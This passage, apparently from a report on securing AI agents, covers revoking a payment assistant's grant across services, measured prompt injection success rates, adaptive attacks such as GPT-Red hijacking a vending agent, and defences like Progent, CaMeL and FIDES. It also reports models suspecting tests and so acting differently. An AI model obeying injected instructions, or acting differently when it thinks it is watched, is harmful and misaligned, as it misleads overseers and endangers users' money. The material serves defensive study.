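Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that all effects cease on a stop.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, checked a *harness*, the program that runs an agent's model and tools, against 30 requirements. Joshi had built the harness and was the only judge. It met 11 requirements and failed 14, and five went untested. It failed the requirement about stopping, even though it had passed the tests for that requirement's central rule, that no new tool call or request starts after a stop. The rule covers only new calls, so a harness could satisfy it while a payment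 tool that was already running went on to pay Northfield.

### Stopping one grant's work across several services

The company therefore needs evidence from the services where actions take effect. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol called *root-scoped quiescence* for collecting it. Quiescence here means that a withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected action, though work under other grants may continue.

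The company must first list every agent, service and message channel that work under the grant can reach. Each piece of work must also record which grant it relies on. The protocol then has five steps:

1. Retire the grant's current version. Suppose the manager's grant is at version 1. A central record marks that version as retired and moves the counter to 2. In the same transaction, it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 1. Moving the counter doesn't authorize anything, so the manager would have to issue a new grant to let the assistant work again.
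2. Block new authority under the retired version. The authorization server refuses to issue, pass on, reactivate or widen any authority that relies on version 1. The queued payments can still go out at this point because they already have the authority they need.
3. Place a fence at each service. The service records the fence in the same log as the actions it accepts, so every action comes either before or after it. The service refuses any later action that relies on version 1. For each action it accepted before the fence but after step 1, or that was still unfinished at step 1, it must issue a receipt.
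4. Account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique ID and must end in exactly one way: a listed service accepts it, a fence blocks it, or it expires under a deadline that the system enforces.
5. Collect a signed report from each service and combine the reports into a verdict.

Each service's own log gives the order of events at that service, so the protocol doesn't have to compare clocks on different machines, which were a source of error for the reservations described earlier.

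Step 4 is necessary because separate reports can miss work that is moving between services. Suppose one service reports an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another reports an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but there is still work in progress. The protocol therefore requires that

messages sent before the grant was retired = messages with exactly one final outcome.

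It compares message IDs as well as the number of messages, because with a count alone, a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another.

There are three possible verdicts:

- *Stopped* means that every listed service has a fence, every message has a final outcome, and no work can still act under the retired version.
- *Not stopped* means that the evidence shows something still live, such as a queued payment at a service without a fence.
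- *Cannot tell* means that evidence is missing or contradictory, but nothing collected so far proves that work is still live.

If one service has live work and another doesn't respond, the verdict is "not stopped", because the live work is enough to decide it. A verdict never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. The company has to get the missing evidence.

### The three queued payments

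At 10:00 the manager revokes the assistant's grant, and the central record retires version 1. The payment service installs its fence three seconds later. All three queued payments rely on version 1, so the service can report immediately that the fence blocks them, and the company doesn't have to wait until 10:05 to see whether they go out.

The sub-agent has two bank checks on its list, one for the manager and one for the purchasing department. The manager's check stops, but the sub-agent can finish purchasing's check because, as under VERA, it keeps the authority it got from purchasing. When the assistant's request for another check arrives, the fence at the sub-agent blocks that too, which gives the message its final outcome. The verdict is "stopped", even though the sub-agent is still running.

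The manager's check could continue only if purchasing's grant was enough to authorize that exact check. The system would have to make a new authorization decision, switch the check to purchasing's grant in one step, and issue a single-use receipt, not just relabel the check as purchasing's work. If the check had needed approval from both departments, losing the manager's approval would stop it.

Small changes to this example lead to different verdicts:

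| What happens after 10:00 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The fence blocks all three payments, and every message has a final outcome | Stopped |
| One payment goes out two seconds after the revocation, before the fence, and the service issues a receipt for it | Stopped, with one payment made |
| The payment service has no fence yet, and the payments are still in its queue | Not stopped |
| The payment service doesn't answer, and nothing shows that work is still live elsewhere | Cannot tell |

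In the second row, "stopped" means only that the retired grant cannot cause any further payments. The manager still has to read the receipts to find out whether a payment has already gone out.

### The test in a local simulation

Zhu and Wang, both of the company Accentrust, tested their own protocol in 17 cases on a local simulation. The simulation kept the central record in a file and ran the worker as a separate process. Its "actions" were only log entries, and it never contacted a real provider.

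The most useful comparison is between cases in which the worker had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. In two cases, the worker acknowledged a cancellation but the action still went through. The action also went through in a third case, where the simulation retired the grant but had no fence. In two other cases, with both a retired grant and a fence, the simulated service refused the action. It also refused after a restart, and when a process that had opened the record before the revocation tried to act on its old copy.

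All 17 cases ended as expected. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected results, and the simulated service was built to obey the fence, so this mainly shows that their program follows the protocol. It doesn't show how many real services could supply the required reports, or how long they would take to do so. Some cases were labelled with names such as MCP and A2A, but the tests included no software that uses those protocols.

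A separately written checker read the logs from all 17 cases and reached the expected result in each. Zhu and Wang then altered logs in 44 ways, for example so that a message appeared to be sent after the revocation. They recalculated the checksums each time, so the checker could not detect the change from a mismatch alone. It rejected all 44 altered logs, so it does more than confirm that a log is intact. It would still accept a consistent log in which a service had falsely reported what it did.

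Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly returns "stopped" if nine assumptions hold. These include a complete list of services, reliable records of which grant each job relies on, and fences that survive a crash. To prove that a verdict of "stopped" will eventually arrive, they need two more assumptions, that services eventually respond and that messages eventually reach an outcome. If a service stays offline forever, the company may never get that verdict.

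### Services that cannot provide the evidence

Some services offer no way to check on a job, block it or make it expire. Suppose the company has sent jobs to two such services, and one has finished while the other will make a payment at 10:30. If both jobs look the same from outside, any test based only on what the company can see must give the same result for both, and a result of "stopped" would be wrong for one of them. The only safe result is "cannot tell", and better software on the company's side cannot change this.

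The company can avoid some of the problem by keeping each job in its own queue, where it can install a fence, until the last moment. Once it hands a job to such a service, it should assume the job may still run.

A service that the company forgot to list is more dangerous, because the protocol can't detect that evidence is missing. Like the check at a single service, the verdict depends on complete mediation, so the verdict could be "stopped" while a payment was on its way by an unlisted route. Stopping the work also doesn't erase what the assistant has read, such as Northfield's bank details.

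### Making up for an action after the commit point

If a payment has already gone out, the company may be able to reverse it or compensate for it. A *reversal* cancels the effect of the original action, as when a provider returns a payment in full. *Compensation* leaves the original action in place and makes up for it with another, such as a credit against Northfield's next invoice. Some actions allow only compensation. Once a supplier has read an email, for example, the company can only send a correction.

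Software engineers have a pattern for this called a *saga*, which divides a long job into steps and gives each step a planned action to compensate for it. Zhu and Wang point out that this compensation is an explicit action and doesn't follow automatically from a revocation. It needs its own authorization. If the assistant tried to arrange a refund under its old grant, a working fence should block the refund just as it blocks a payment. The manager would have to arrange the refund herself or issue a new, narrow grant for it.

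The order also matters, so the company should install the fence first, then find out whether the payment went out, and only then compensate. If it asks Northfield for a refund before it knows this, it may be asking for money that Northfield never received. If it records a credit while the payment is still in the queue and no fence is in place, the payment may go out afterwards.

### A stop procedure, with evidence for each step

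The company should prepare this procedure before it gives the assistant real work, because some of the evidence cannot be reconstructed later. It should also keep a separate operator account for sending cancel requests, because the assistant may be unable to cancel its own tasks once the company revokes its grant. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, for example, describes an A2A server on which callers with limited tokens need permission to run agents in order to cancel a task, and revoking the grant may remove that permission.

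| Step | Evidence to demand | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the work, using a record kept outside the assistant | A list of every service, sub-agent, queue, scheduled job and task ID | The assistant's own account of what it was doing |
| 2. Retire the grant and block new authority | A saved record of the retirement, and a refused request for a new token | A success message from the authorization server |
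| 3. Place a fence at every service on the list | The fence's position in each service's log, and a refused harmless test action under the old grant | Confirmation that the service received the request |
| 4. Cancel every task from the operator account | The final status of each task, checked against the actions that the service recorded | An acknowledgement, silence or "not found" |
| 5. Account for messages between services | One final outcome for every message ID | Empty queues at both ends |
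| 6. Check any work that continues | The current grant that each job relies on, with a receipt for any job that switched grants | The fact that the sub-agent still has valid authority from someone |
| 7. Find out what went out before the fences | A receipt or provider's record for every action | The absence of a reply |
| 8. Combine the evidence into a verdict | A report from every service, with no gaps or contradictions | A time limit that has passed without trouble |
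| 9. Reverse or compensate for unwanted actions | A new authorization, and the provider's confirmation of the result | A request for a refund |

The early steps help even if the company cannot complete the later ones. Fencing the payment service would block all three payments even if the sub-agent never sends a report.

If the payment service doesn't respond, the company can try to block the payments further along, for example by asking its bank to hold all outgoing payments from that account. The hold would also delay payments the company wants to make, including wages if they come from the same account. Giving the assistant a separate account for supplier payments would limit the disruption.

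## How often agents follow injected instructions, and why a rate is not a limit

The stop procedure begins when someone decides to stop the assistant, which was too late to prevent the 9:50 payment. The assistant made that payment on an attacker's instructions before the manager noticed anything. Before the company relies on the assistant, it will want to know how often an email can make it do this. AI developers now publish these rates, and the best are very low. The rates help in choosing a model, but they don't limit what an attacker can make the assistant do.

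### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

The assistant's model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of text. It processes this text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and uses all of them to predict each new one. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to take account of them, but they are tokens too. Nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the email from having the same effect as a sentence from the manager.

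Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs pasted whatever a visitor typed into a web form into a database command, so visitors could add their own commands. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separate channels for instructions and other text.

It would also be hard to decide what belongs in each channel. An invoice is a request for money, and the manager wants the assistant to act on it, so the assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email. It has to judge from their meaning which ones she would want it to follow.

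### Training, marking and detecting

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions, a ranking OpenAI calls an *instruction hierarchy*. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a web page or an email. OpenAI's newer models learn this partly from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defending model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Without the requirement to finish, a model could resist every attack by ignoring all email, even when its task depends on reading it. OpenAI reports that this training left the models' scores for capability and needless refusals unchanged.

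Another approach is *spotlighting*, which Microsoft uses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Software alters untrusted text in a consistent way, for example by putting a special character between the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text altered this way. In Microsoft's own experiments in 2024, spotlighting cut the success rate of a set of attacks from over 50% to under 2%.

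A *detector* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injected instruction. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one. Detectors must be very accurate because injected instructions are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and a detector catches 99% of these emails but also flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will block about 100 legitimate emails for every attack it catches, and the manager will soon stop reading its warnings.

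Using several defences together helps, but you can't always multiply their failure rates. If a detector misses 1% of attacks and the model follows 1%, both fail on one attack in 10,000 only if the attacks that get past the detector are no more likely than others to work on the model. That may not hold, because an attacker can look for text that gets past both.

### What an attack success rate measures

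The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but the figure changes with what the tester counts. The Decoder reports that in a 2025 competition, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents and about 62,000 succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. The attackers broke every system at least once, so the rate per system was 100%. VentureBeat similarly distinguishes, in Anthropic's figures, between the share of attempts that succeed and the share of test scenarios in which at least one succeeds.

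The tester also has to define success. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition whose attackers had two objectives, to hijack an agent and to keep the user from noticing. An attack that moved money but showed up in the agent's summary would have met only the first, although the money would still be gone. Even under this strict definition, all 13 models failed at least once. The competition drew 464 attackers and more than 272,000 attacks. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which make models of this kind, co-wrote the paper.

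How often an agent follows injected instructions can depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to its defences. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, and plants instructions in the material the agent reads. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute used it to test an agent built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while one that the testers developed for this agent succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now obsolete, but the agent's defences were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attack.

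The success rate of injection attacks also depends on the task. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with up to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

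A rate is therefore of little use to the company unless the tester states the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted, what counted as success, what the agent was doing and which safeguards were on.

### The latest figures

Several developers report results on tests by Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that runs public competitions. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories.

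The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The July figures are Anthropic's, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

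| Published by | Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
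| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two rates because the companies used different sets of attacks. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. Comparisons within one publication are safer. In the tracker, Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable.

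Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports in its summary that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red, count individual attempts. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such rates describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI's tests also rank models differently from Gray Swan's. Sol did slightly worse than Terra and Luna, the other versions of GPT-5.6, in OpenAI's indirect tests, but it is the most robust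 of the three in the Anthropic passage that Schneier quotes.

VentureBeat reports that in a separate test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser-agent scenarios.

An agent that follows no injected instructions in 129 test scenarios may still follow some in other situations. If the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, an agent that follows 2.3% of injected instructions would still follow none in the test about one time in 20. But the scenarios are not a random sample, because a real attacker looks for situations that nobody has tested.

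Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. In his post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi calls the model's resistance to injection world class, but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the published rate at which it follows injected instructions will be too low.

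### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Published defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences that relied on training, marking or detection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

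GPT-Red has had similar success against a commercial model, GPT-5.1. OpenAI recreated the scenarios of an earlier public competition, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of those it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in a small share of them. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut one item's price to the $0.50 minimum, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. Setting prices and cancelling orders were presumably part of the agent's job, so checking whether each action was within its scope would have allowed all three.

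OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models. Those models' good results against GPT-Red are weak evidence by themselves, because they were trained on its attacks. The fall on Gray Swan's test, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, is better evidence that the training carries over to other attacks. But Gray Swan had collected those 1,810 attacks by April, five months before Astra's release. The "15 attempts" are an estimate from this fixed collection, so they don't show how Astra would perform against someone who spent weeks studying it.

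Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security. OpenAI's experience partly supports him. The company has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass almost everything in them. As recently as April, according to VentureBeat, the only injection results in its system card for GPT-5.5 came from known attacks of this kind.

Fixed tests can also rank models wrongly. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with direct attacks, both as single messages and as conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate of all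 in conversations, about 8%. Because the attacks were direct, these rates aren't comparable with those for hidden instructions, but the change in ranking is still informative.

Even one setting can change the result. Switching on reasoning roughly halved the conversation rate for Grok 4.1 Fast. For Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with safeguards, switching off extended thinking lowered the rate from 0.5% to zero. The company should therefore test the assistant in the configuration it plans to use, with testers who can revise their attacks, and repeat the test whenever the model or a setting changes.

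### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an assistant follows injected instructions in 0.5% of attempts, the chance that it follows them at least once in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Anyone with the assistant's address can write to it, so an attacker could make 200 attempts in a working week by sending 40 emails a day.

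| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 7.2% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 39% |

Making the model ten times less likely to follow an injected instruction helps a lot against an attacker who tries 15 times, but much less against one who tries 1,000 times. Limiting how many emails from unknown senders reach the assistant would therefore also reduce the risk.

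Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares the formula with measured results, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
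| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, probably because the rate for one attempt is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In one, each attempt has a 5% chance of working, and in the other nine, no attempt works. The average is 0.5%, but in a randomly chosen scenario there is only about a 10% chance that at least one of 200 attempts works. If a company's assistant resembles the vulnerable scenario, at least one of 200 attempts will almost certainly work.

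The formula's result can also be too low. It assumes that the 200th attempt is no better than the first, but a skilled attacker learns from failures. The published rate may also come from weaker attacks than a determined criminal would use.

Outcomes at different companies aren't independent either. If an attacker sends one email to 200 companies whose assistants follow such emails 0.5% of the time, it will hijack one assistant on average. The actual number will probably be close to one if the companies use different models and settings, but is more likely to be none or a great many if they all use the same model in the same way. Using different models doesn't remove this problem, since Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on other models.

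### Whether better models can solve the problem

As rates have fallen, The Decoder has raised the possibility that the problem is close to solved for browser agents, citing a test of Opus 5 in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. AI labs have been more cautious. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and it plans to keep training stronger versions of GPT-Red to harden later models. When Anthropic reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate to 1% in an earlier test, it still called that a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS.

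SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that changes to models alone may never eliminate prompt injection, because current designs cannot reliably tell data from instructions. The agency describes a language model as an inherently confusable deputy.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection as the top threat to language-model applications in August 2026. It advises designers to assume that attackers will get past the boundary around a model's instructions, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*. Recorded incidents remain relatively few. Attacks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because a hijacked agent's actions look ordinary in a log.

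There is also a formal argument that training alone cannot succeed. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training shrinks the weight of the bad component, w, but not to zero. When the model reads some text, the odds in favour of the bad component become

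[w ÷ (1 − w)] × [probability of the text under the bad component ÷ probability under the good one].

Suppose w is one in a million, and each sentence of the text is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After 20 sentences, the text is 2^20 (about a million) times as likely under the bad component, so the odds are roughly even. Reducing w lengthens the text needed to reach even odds but doesn't rule it out.

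This result applies to a real model only if the model behaves like such a mixture, some text distinguishes the two components, and the attacker can get enough of that text in front of the model. The proof shows that the text exists, but not that anyone could find it with reasonable effort. It also covers only the model, so ordinary software could still refuse a payment whatever the model writes.

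Neither the laboratories nor their critics claim that training can stop every future attack. They disagree about whether successful attacks could become so rare and expensive that most criminals give up. The falling rates make this plausible for common attacks, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker with a specific target and time to prepare. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are also becoming more sophisticated, according to iAfrica.

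### What holds when the model is fully hijacked

A guarantee limits what the assistant can do even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, as in Dantuluri and Sundi's test for grants. It doesn't depend on how often hijacking happens.

Under the earlier limit of ten payments a day of up to $5,000 each, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can take up to $50,000 a day. If the attacker always takes the full amount and the chance of a hijacking on a given day is 5%, the company loses an average of $2,500 a day. A better model that cuts the chance to 0.5% reduces the average to $250, but the most the company can lose in a day is still $50,000. Halving the limit on each payment would halve both the average and the maximum.

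The maximum holds only if the payment service counts every payment and the assistant has no other way to pay. The company's engineers can check both conditions without predicting what an attacker will write.

Within the limits of the grant, the model's resistance to injected instructions still matters a great deal. An email could get the agent to pay Northfield twice without breaking any rule in the grant. Only the model's judgement can prevent that payment, unless other software restricts which actions an email can influence.

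## Restricting which actions untrusted content can influence

The simplest way to restrict an email's influence is to have software check each action the model proposes against a list of rules. More ambitious designs also record which details of the action came from the email, so the rules can depend on each detail's source.

### Rules on tool calls and their arguments

An agent affects the outside world through its tools. A *tool call* names a tool and gives its *arguments*, the details the tool needs. To pay Northfield, the assistant calls the payment tool with an account number and an amount. Because every call has this fixed structure, ordinary software can check it without interpreting prose.

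*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this check. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. The company might allow the payment tool when the account number is on a list and the amount is at most $5,000. Forbidding rules take priority over allowing ones, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then gets an explanation and can try something else.

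The right policy differs from task to task, so Progent has a language model write it. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. But the agent may need another tool partway through the task, so the model can propose a new policy after seeing the result of a tool call, which an attacker may have written.

Progent compares the new policy with the old one before using it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

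A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an injected instruction that fools the model still can't widen the policy without approval.

This guarantee stops the set of permitted actions from growing, but doesn't determine which actions stay in it. In Shi and colleagues' example, an approved policy lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone, and a tool result then narrows this to one person. If an attacker had written that result, they could have made themselves the only permitted recipient.

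Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, they approved every request to widen a policy, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

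The 1.0% rate was measured in tests and isn't guaranteed, because a model wrote the policies and could leave them too broad. A company gets a firmer limit by writing some rules itself. Progent supports fixed rules that apply to every task, and model-written policies can't allow anything those rules forbid.

However, Progent checks only the values in a call and does not record where they came from, so it cannot distinguish an amount the manager typed from one a stranger put in an email. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as text that persuades an agent to choose one product over other valid options.

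### Writing the plan before anyone reads the email

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A *planning model* receives the user's request and directs the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them, and the planning model refers to those values by name.

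An email then can't add steps to the plan, but it can still supply details for existing steps. If the plan is to pay the account named in the email, an attacker can redirect the payment by naming a different one.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced from Google DeepMind in 2025, adds labels to deal with this. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later design that adds a way to verify CaMeL's plans before they run, describes the original mechanism. It would handle an invoice like this:

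1. The manager asks the assistant to pay Northfield's latest invoice. The planning model sees only her request and the available tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly "find Northfield's latest invoice email; extract the account number and the amount; pay that amount to that account".
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
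3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount. Both values keep the email's label. If the program later adds a delivery charge to the amount, the total depends on the email too, so it also carries the label.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter gives a policy the proposed call, its arguments and their labels. The policy returns "allow" or "deny".

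Suppose the company's policy permits payment only to accounts in its vendor register, which lists suppliers' approved bank accounts. The table shows the effects different emails could have.

| What the attacker puts in the email | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger | Nothing happens, because the plan has no step that forwards email |
| The attacker's own account number | The policy denies the payment, because the account isn't in the register |
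| The account number of another registered supplier | The wrong supplier gets the money, unless the policy also requires the account to be Northfield's |
| Northfield's real account, with $4,900 instead of $490 | The payment goes out |
| A second copy of an invoice that the company has already paid | Northfield gets paid twice, unless the policy also checks invoice numbers |

The false amount gets through even though every label is correct. The interpreter labels the amount as coming from an email, but the amounts on genuine invoices have the same label. A policy that refused all such amounts would stop the assistant from paying anyone. The company needs a second source for the amount, such as its own purchase order, and a policy that compares the two.

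CaMeL guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted text can't add, remove or reorder steps beyond the choices already written into the plan. The policies limit what that text can put into each step. Both protections assume that the manager's request is genuine, that the planning model understood it, that the labels and policies are right, and that no tool can run outside the interpreter.

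Using Python makes it harder to prove, before a program runs, where its data can go. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a Python program can change the type of a variable, jump to another part of the code after an error, and inspect or alter itself while running.

### Choosing each step without seeing the email

A plan written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead lets the planning model choose one step at a time while hiding untrusted text from it. *Information-flow control* means labelling data by source and restricting which actions the labelled data may influence.

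Each label in FIDES has two parts. *Integrity* records whether the data is trusted, and *confidentiality* records who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label on both counts. Trusted and untrusted text together are untrusted. If the manager and the accounts team may read one document, and the manager and the lawyers may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

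{manager, accounts} ∩ {manager, lawyers} = {manager}.

A simple agent with these labels soon becomes useless. Once it reads a single email from a stranger, its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and so does every action it proposes afterwards. FIDES avoids this by putting the email in a *variable*, a named container that the planning model can refer to without seeing inside. The invoice would go through these steps:

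1. The planning model asks to read Northfield's latest email. FIDES puts the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model to extract the amount. The answer goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model looks up Northfield in the vendor register. The name came from the manager's request and the company maintains the register, so the account number is trusted.
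4. The planning model proposes the payment. FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents and checks the labels. The decision to pay and the account number are trusted, but the amount is untrusted.

FIDES's basic policy for consequential actions, such as payments, would refuse this call because one argument is untrusted. The company could use a looser policy that requires a trusted decision and a trusted account number but accepts an untrusted amount. That policy would leave it vulnerable to the same false invoice as under CaMeL.

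Labels also apply to what the agent writes. Suppose an earlier email led the assistant to enter the attacker's account in the vendor register. In FIDES's formal model, the new entry keeps the email's untrusted label, so it can't count as an approved account for a later payment. A real register would need a field to store that label, and many databases don't have one.

If the labels are right, the basic policy guarantees that no consequential action depends on untrusted data. Another policy restricts where confidential data may go and supports a property called *explicit secrecy*, meaning that confidential data doesn't flow directly into places where outsiders can see it. Costa and colleagues don't claim to stop indirect leaks. If the assistant writes to Northfield only when a confidential budget has run out, the email's arrival reveals that the budget has run out, even if the text never mentions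 it.

### How much work the label checks prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging the results over five runs. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES running but its policies turned off, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still open a variable and read the text inside. With the policies on, none succeeded.

The policies also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that didn't hide text in variables. So the security comes from checking labels, and hiding text lets the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent can't know what steps to take until it sees the data.

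| Type of task | No defence | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

If the four types count equally, the completion rate falls from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o rather than the policies, because the model often confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so a current one might lose less.

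Even a better model would not complete every banking task, because many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

Costa and colleagues used only one form of attack. This matters less than it would in a test of a model's judgement, because the checks don't depend on how an attacker phrases an instruction. A bigger limitation is that the researchers labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to decide what to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from.

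### Agents that operate a screen

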